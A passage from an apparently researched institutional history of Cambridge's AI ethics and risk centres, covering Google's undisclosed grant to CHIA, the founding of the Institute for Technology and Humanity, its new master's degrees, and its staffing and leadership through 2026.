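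In November 2026, CHIA signed a three-year agreement with a science and policy centre at the California Institute of Technology, covering joint research and plans for student exchanges (CHIA, 2026).

### Google's grant

The University announced two separate arrangements with Google on 17 October 2023. The first was a multi-year research agreement under which Google's scientists could work with academics across the University. The second was a grant to CHIA, which made Google the centre's first funding partner. The University's *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research* described the grant as "unrestricted", which normally means the recipient can decide how to spend it. The money supported research on subjects such as responsible AI, robotics and healthcare, and doctoral places for students from under-represented groups.

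The University did not publish the amount. No figure appears in Hassan (2023), in *Google to fund new AI research centre at University of Cambridge*, in ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI* or in the report by Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper.

Google had probably begun funding CHIA before the announcement. Korhonen said the company had been with CHIA "from the start of our journey", and a Google-funded doctoral student was already working there on technology for people with motor disabilities when the gift was announced. CHIA may therefore have had Google money for some or all of the fifteen months in which it had no publicly announced funder.

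None of these reports quoted anyone who objected to the grant. Varsity mentioned a protest at the Cambridge Union, but it was against OpenAI, not Google, and took place on 1 November, two weeks after the University's announcement. Varsity wrongly presented the Google agreement as coming after the protest.

Still, a familiar objection to this kind of funding is that Google, which sells AI products, has an interest in what researchers conclude about responsible AI and in what governments then require of companies. Even without instructions from Google, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid projects that would embarrass the company, perhaps without noticing. Google also benefits from having its name next to Cambridge's on work about ethics, whatever the work finds.

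The ties between the two institutions make this concern harder to dismiss, though they are not evidence that Google influenced CHIA's research. Ghahramani, who had been CFI's first deputy director, was by 2023 both a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, and the University credited him with leading the expanded partnership. DeepMind had also endowed the professorship held by Neil Lawrence, one of the academics who publicly welcomed CHIA's launch. The University ended its announcement of the grant with an estimate, from a report Google had commissioned, that AI could add more than £400 billion to the British economy by 2030.

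Korhonen argued for the partnership on the grounds that Google had helped make CHIA's interdisciplinary research possible and that cooperation between universities and industry would remain "vital" to human-inspired AI. (Hassan also attributes to her a remark about "our world-leading British academic institutions", but Matt Brittin, a Google executive, said it.) Jessica Montgomery, the director of ai@cam, the University's AI programme, argued that turning advances in AI into public benefits required research closely linked to real needs. She expected the wider agreement to support work across Cambridge.

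These are good reasons to work with Google, which has expertise and computing resources that few universities can match, but they do not directly address independence. The best defence of CHIA's independence is that the grant was unrestricted, because a company that cannot choose the projects has less control over the results. CHIA still has an incentive to keep Google happy, and the strength of that incentive depends on how much the centre would lose if Google stopped paying. CHIA could manage without the grant if it covered only a few doctoral students, but the incentive would be much stronger if it paid for most of the centre's work. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth without knowing the sum.

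## The Institute for Technology and Humanity: one home, new degrees and teaching posts

On 21 November 2023, five weeks after announcing Google's grant to CHIA, the University launched the ITH in the School of Arts and Humanities, with Stephen Cave of CFI as director. CSER, CFI and CHIA joined the institute but kept their names and leaders. Within two years, CSER and CHIA each had an approved master's degree and new academics to run it.

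### The launch

The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* argued for combining the centres mainly because managing a new technology takes knowledge of history, politics, psychology and ethics as well as of the technology itself. Cave said the last industrial revolution had made people richer but had also fuelled fascism, communism and colonial expansion.

Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, had a more practical reason. She wanted CHIA, which builds AI systems, to work with CSER and CFI, which mostly study how technology affects society. She also expected CHIA's future students to benefit from the other centres' knowledge of ethics.

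The Institute for Technology and Humanity described its role modestly, as a home for the centres "as they continue work in their respective areas" and an "umbrella structure" for joint projects where opportunities arose. The centres did not merge. Korhonen still ran CHIA and Matthew Connelly still ran CSER. CFI kept its partnership with Imperial College London, where Dorian Peters, one of CFI's associate directors, worked two days a week. BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* opened with the news that Cambridge had set up "a new centre" for AI and technology, which made the institute sound newer than it was.

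The University promised research on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI and "emotion-enhanced" AI. It planned scholarships and more master's and doctoral courses on the ethics of technology and on human-centred robotics. It did not name a donor or give a budget. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) mentions £10 million from the British government, but this was for research on extreme risks in general, not for the ITH.

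### An institution without a seat

The ITH probably existed before its launch. A trade report on the Google grant in October 2023 already described CHIA as part of it, so the University seems to have settled the arrangement by then. The launch announcements don't include the date the institute was set up administratively.

Web searches found no notice in the *Reporter* creating the ITH, but they could have missed one. Searching is harder because the University's launch story also called it the "Institute for Humanity and Technology" and the "Institute of Technology and Humanity". Evans pointed out in the debate over the Bennett School that the word "institute" does not establish a body's formal standing.

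In an early 2025 job advert, the University of Cambridge listed the ITH as one of eleven institutions in the School of the Arts and Humanities, alongside eight faculties, CRASSH and the Language Centre. The University's *Council of the School of the Arts and Humanities* lists a representative for each of the other ten in 2023–24 but none for the ITH, and the council does not appear to have co-opted anyone from it. The ITH launched that year, so the University may have added a seat since. But for at least its first few months, the ITH belonged to the School without a seat on the council, which makes the School's case for new professorships.

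The ITH was nevertheless a substantial part of the School. In June 2026 it advertised for a permanent manager to run its administration and oversee spending of about £6 million a year, six times what the Leverhulme grant had provided annually for CFI and its partners. In early 2025 the School had given its total budget as more than £45 million, though one of these figures may include research grants that the other leaves out.

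The manager would work with the institute's directors but report to the School's Deputy Secretary, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026). The centres had therefore gained a shared administration under this manager.

### CFI's head start in teaching

CFI was offering a degree, the MSt (Master of Studies) in AI Ethics and Society, two years before the ITH launched. Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* describes a two-year, part-time course that would take its first students in October 2021.

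CFI ran the course with the Institute of Continuing Education, which teaches adults and lies outside the six Schools. The partnership suited a course for people with jobs, who would take classes online and come to a Cambridge college for intensive weeks. Cave hoped to attract developers, policymakers and businesspeople who were already deciding how to use AI.

By the time of the ITH's launch, Peters could report students from most of the major technology companies, as well as lawyers, artists, journalists and people from city councils and the National Health Service. (The University described the course as going into its fourth year. If the first students arrived in October 2021 as planned, it was in its third.)

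CFI had also just started an MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. An MPhil, or Master of Philosophy, is a postgraduate degree that Cambridge awards in many subjects. CFI wanted a PhD programme too, but in early 2025 the University of Cambridge still described one as a possible future course.

### Two degrees in one issue of the *Reporter*

The General Board announced five new MPhil subjects in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for Examinations* (2024), published on 31 July. CSER would teach Global Risk and Resilience, and CHIA would teach Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. The other three subjects were clinical. All five were to begin on 1 October 2025.

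| | Global Risk and Resilience | Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year full-time or two years part-time | One year full-time or two years part-time |
| Degree Committee that recommended it | Philosophy | Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics |
| Dissertation | Up to 12,000 words | Up to 15,000 words |
| Other assessed work | Two research essays of up to 5,000 words each, a portfolio of up to 2,500 words and a presentation of up to 20 minutes | Five modules, each assessed by a written paper, coursework or both |
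| Oral examination | If the examiners want one | If the examiners want one |

A student at CSER can submit up to 24,500 words, not counting bibliographies. The portfolio is unusual in that it consists of the student's contributions to an exercise, probably one done in a group, and personal reflections on it. In the presentation, the student describes work in progress on the dissertation. CHIA's course is closer to a conventional technical master's. It has compulsory and optional modules, and the list must be available to students by the end of Easter Term in the previous academic year.

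These notices record the firmest formal decisions in the centres' history so far. Both have a date and a text, and the General Board made the decisions on its own authority, without a Grace. Neither notice mentions CSER, CHIA or the ITH by name, so anyone searching the *Reporter* for the centres would miss them. The General Board had approved two subjects for examination without approving, or needing to approve, the bodies that would teach them.

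### Borrowed committees

The ITH had no Degree Committee of its own, so it needed a faculty to recommend each course. The choice of faculty seems to have depended more on personal connections than on subject. Korhonen belonged to the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics, whose Degree Committee recommended a course that could cover robotics and computer vision. CSER had links with Philosophy going back to Huw Price.

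Under the regulations, the Arts and Humanities Interdisciplinary Education Committee approves dissertation topics for both courses, so the philosophy faculty does not have to judge proposals on subjects such as pandemic preparedness. The committee also approves CSER's essay subjects and group exercise, publishes CHIA's list of modules and decides how to examine each one. In the three clinical MPhils, by contrast, the Degree Committee that recommended the course also approves the students' research topics.

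The ITH's academics could design and teach a degree, but they needed a faculty committee to recommend it, the General Board to approve it and the School's education committee to agree the details. The education committee's membership is unclear, so the ITH's academics may well have had influence over it, or even sat on it. The arrangement worked, but it relied on the continued cooperation of two faculties that had their own students to look after.

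Even the Bennett School began without a Degree Committee, so the ITH's lack of one may not mean much. The General Board has since agreed to give the Bennett School a committee, but there is no sign of a similar plan for the ITH.

### The PhD and the first students

On 29 August, the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) advertised the MPhil and a PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence in *Launch of our new courses* (2024). The PhD is not in the July notices. It may not have needed special examination rules, since a PhD depends mainly on a thesis. CHIA already had doctoral students in 2023, before it offered its own PhD. They were presumably registered with other departments, as the Bennett Institute's were.

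CHIA's courses developed quickly compared with CSER in its early years. Korhonen described the course plans at the launch in November 2023, the General Board approved the MPhil eight months later, and the first students were due in October 2025. CHIA already had professors in post, and a master's course can bring in fees.

CSER's course was more of a surprise, because the University had not mentioned a degree in existential risk among its plans at the launch. CSER called the course the world's first full-time postgraduate course in the subject.

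Both MPhils appear to have started on time. Later, the Institute for Technology and Humanity welcomed six new faculty members who would teach "this academic year", almost certainly 2025–26, and CHIA recruited a second teaching associate for its MPhil. It is unclear how many students enrolled.

### Six new teachers, two of them permanent

On 18 July 2024, before the *Reporter* had published the approvals for the new degrees, the University advertised for two academics to lead CHIA's MPhil and PhD (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)*, 2024). The General Board may already have approved the degrees by then, so the order of publication does not prove that recruitment began before approval.

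CSER sought two assistant professors of its own that summer to lead the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. It wanted people with complementary backgrounds, for example one in modelling complex systems and the other in policies for reducing risk. They would have to design modules, supervise students, publish research and build networks outside academia.

All four posts had funding for four years "in the first instance", longer than the usual three-year research grant and enough to teach about four year-groups of full-time students. A few months later, CSER offered its next director only one year.

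CFI's two posts were permanent, which at Cambridge means until retirement age, provided the new assistant professor passes a five-year probation. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in AI and Ethical Design* gave 1 September 2025 as the start date for one of them.

The six people whom the ITH welcomed match the six advertised posts in number, centre and subject, so they very likely filled them.

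| Centre | New assistant professors | Field | Terms in the adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Charlotte Hammer | Global risk, especially infectious disease | Four years at first |
| CSER | Alexandru Marcoci | Global risk, especially AI | Four years at first |
| CHIA | Ariel Goldstein | Cognitive science and AI | Four years at first |
| CHIA | Umang Bhatt | Trustworthy AI | Four years at first |
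| CFI | Dorian Peters | Ethical design | Permanent |
| CFI | Lucius Caviola | Social science of AI | Permanent |

One of them, Peters, had been an associate director at CFI since at least 2023, so the change gave her a more secure job in the same place.

The terms most likely differ because CFI had been teaching since 2021 and could show actual demand, while CSER and CHIA were hiring for courses that had not yet admitted anyone. CFI had also started cautiously. In the summer of 2024, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)* still offered a twelve-month contract to support the MSt. If the MPhils at CSER and CHIA recruit well, the University could move from temporary to permanent posts there too, but the adverts contain no promise of it.

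A third permanent post linked CFI to the Department of Engineering. The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) advertised it as a joint appointment, with teaching duties in both.

### The leadership in 2026

Cave was the ITH's only director at first, but by 2026 he shared the job with Korhonen. The date of the change is unclear, though it had probably happened by late 2025, when CFI advertised for someone to cover for him.

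The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists 27 academic staff, including Shahar Avin, one of CSER's first researchers. Cave and Korhonen also still led CFI and CHIA, helped by executive directors Rachel Adams at CFI and Ramit Debnath at CHIA.

Sharing the job between Cave and Korhonen fitted the original case for the ITH, since Cave came from the study of AI's effects and Korhonen from building it. The leaders of CFI and CHIA now ran the institute together, while S. M. Amadae, the director of CSER, had no equivalent role. CSER was the oldest of the three centres and probably the one that most needed someone to argue for it, because its directorship and both its new teaching posts had been advertised as fixed-term.
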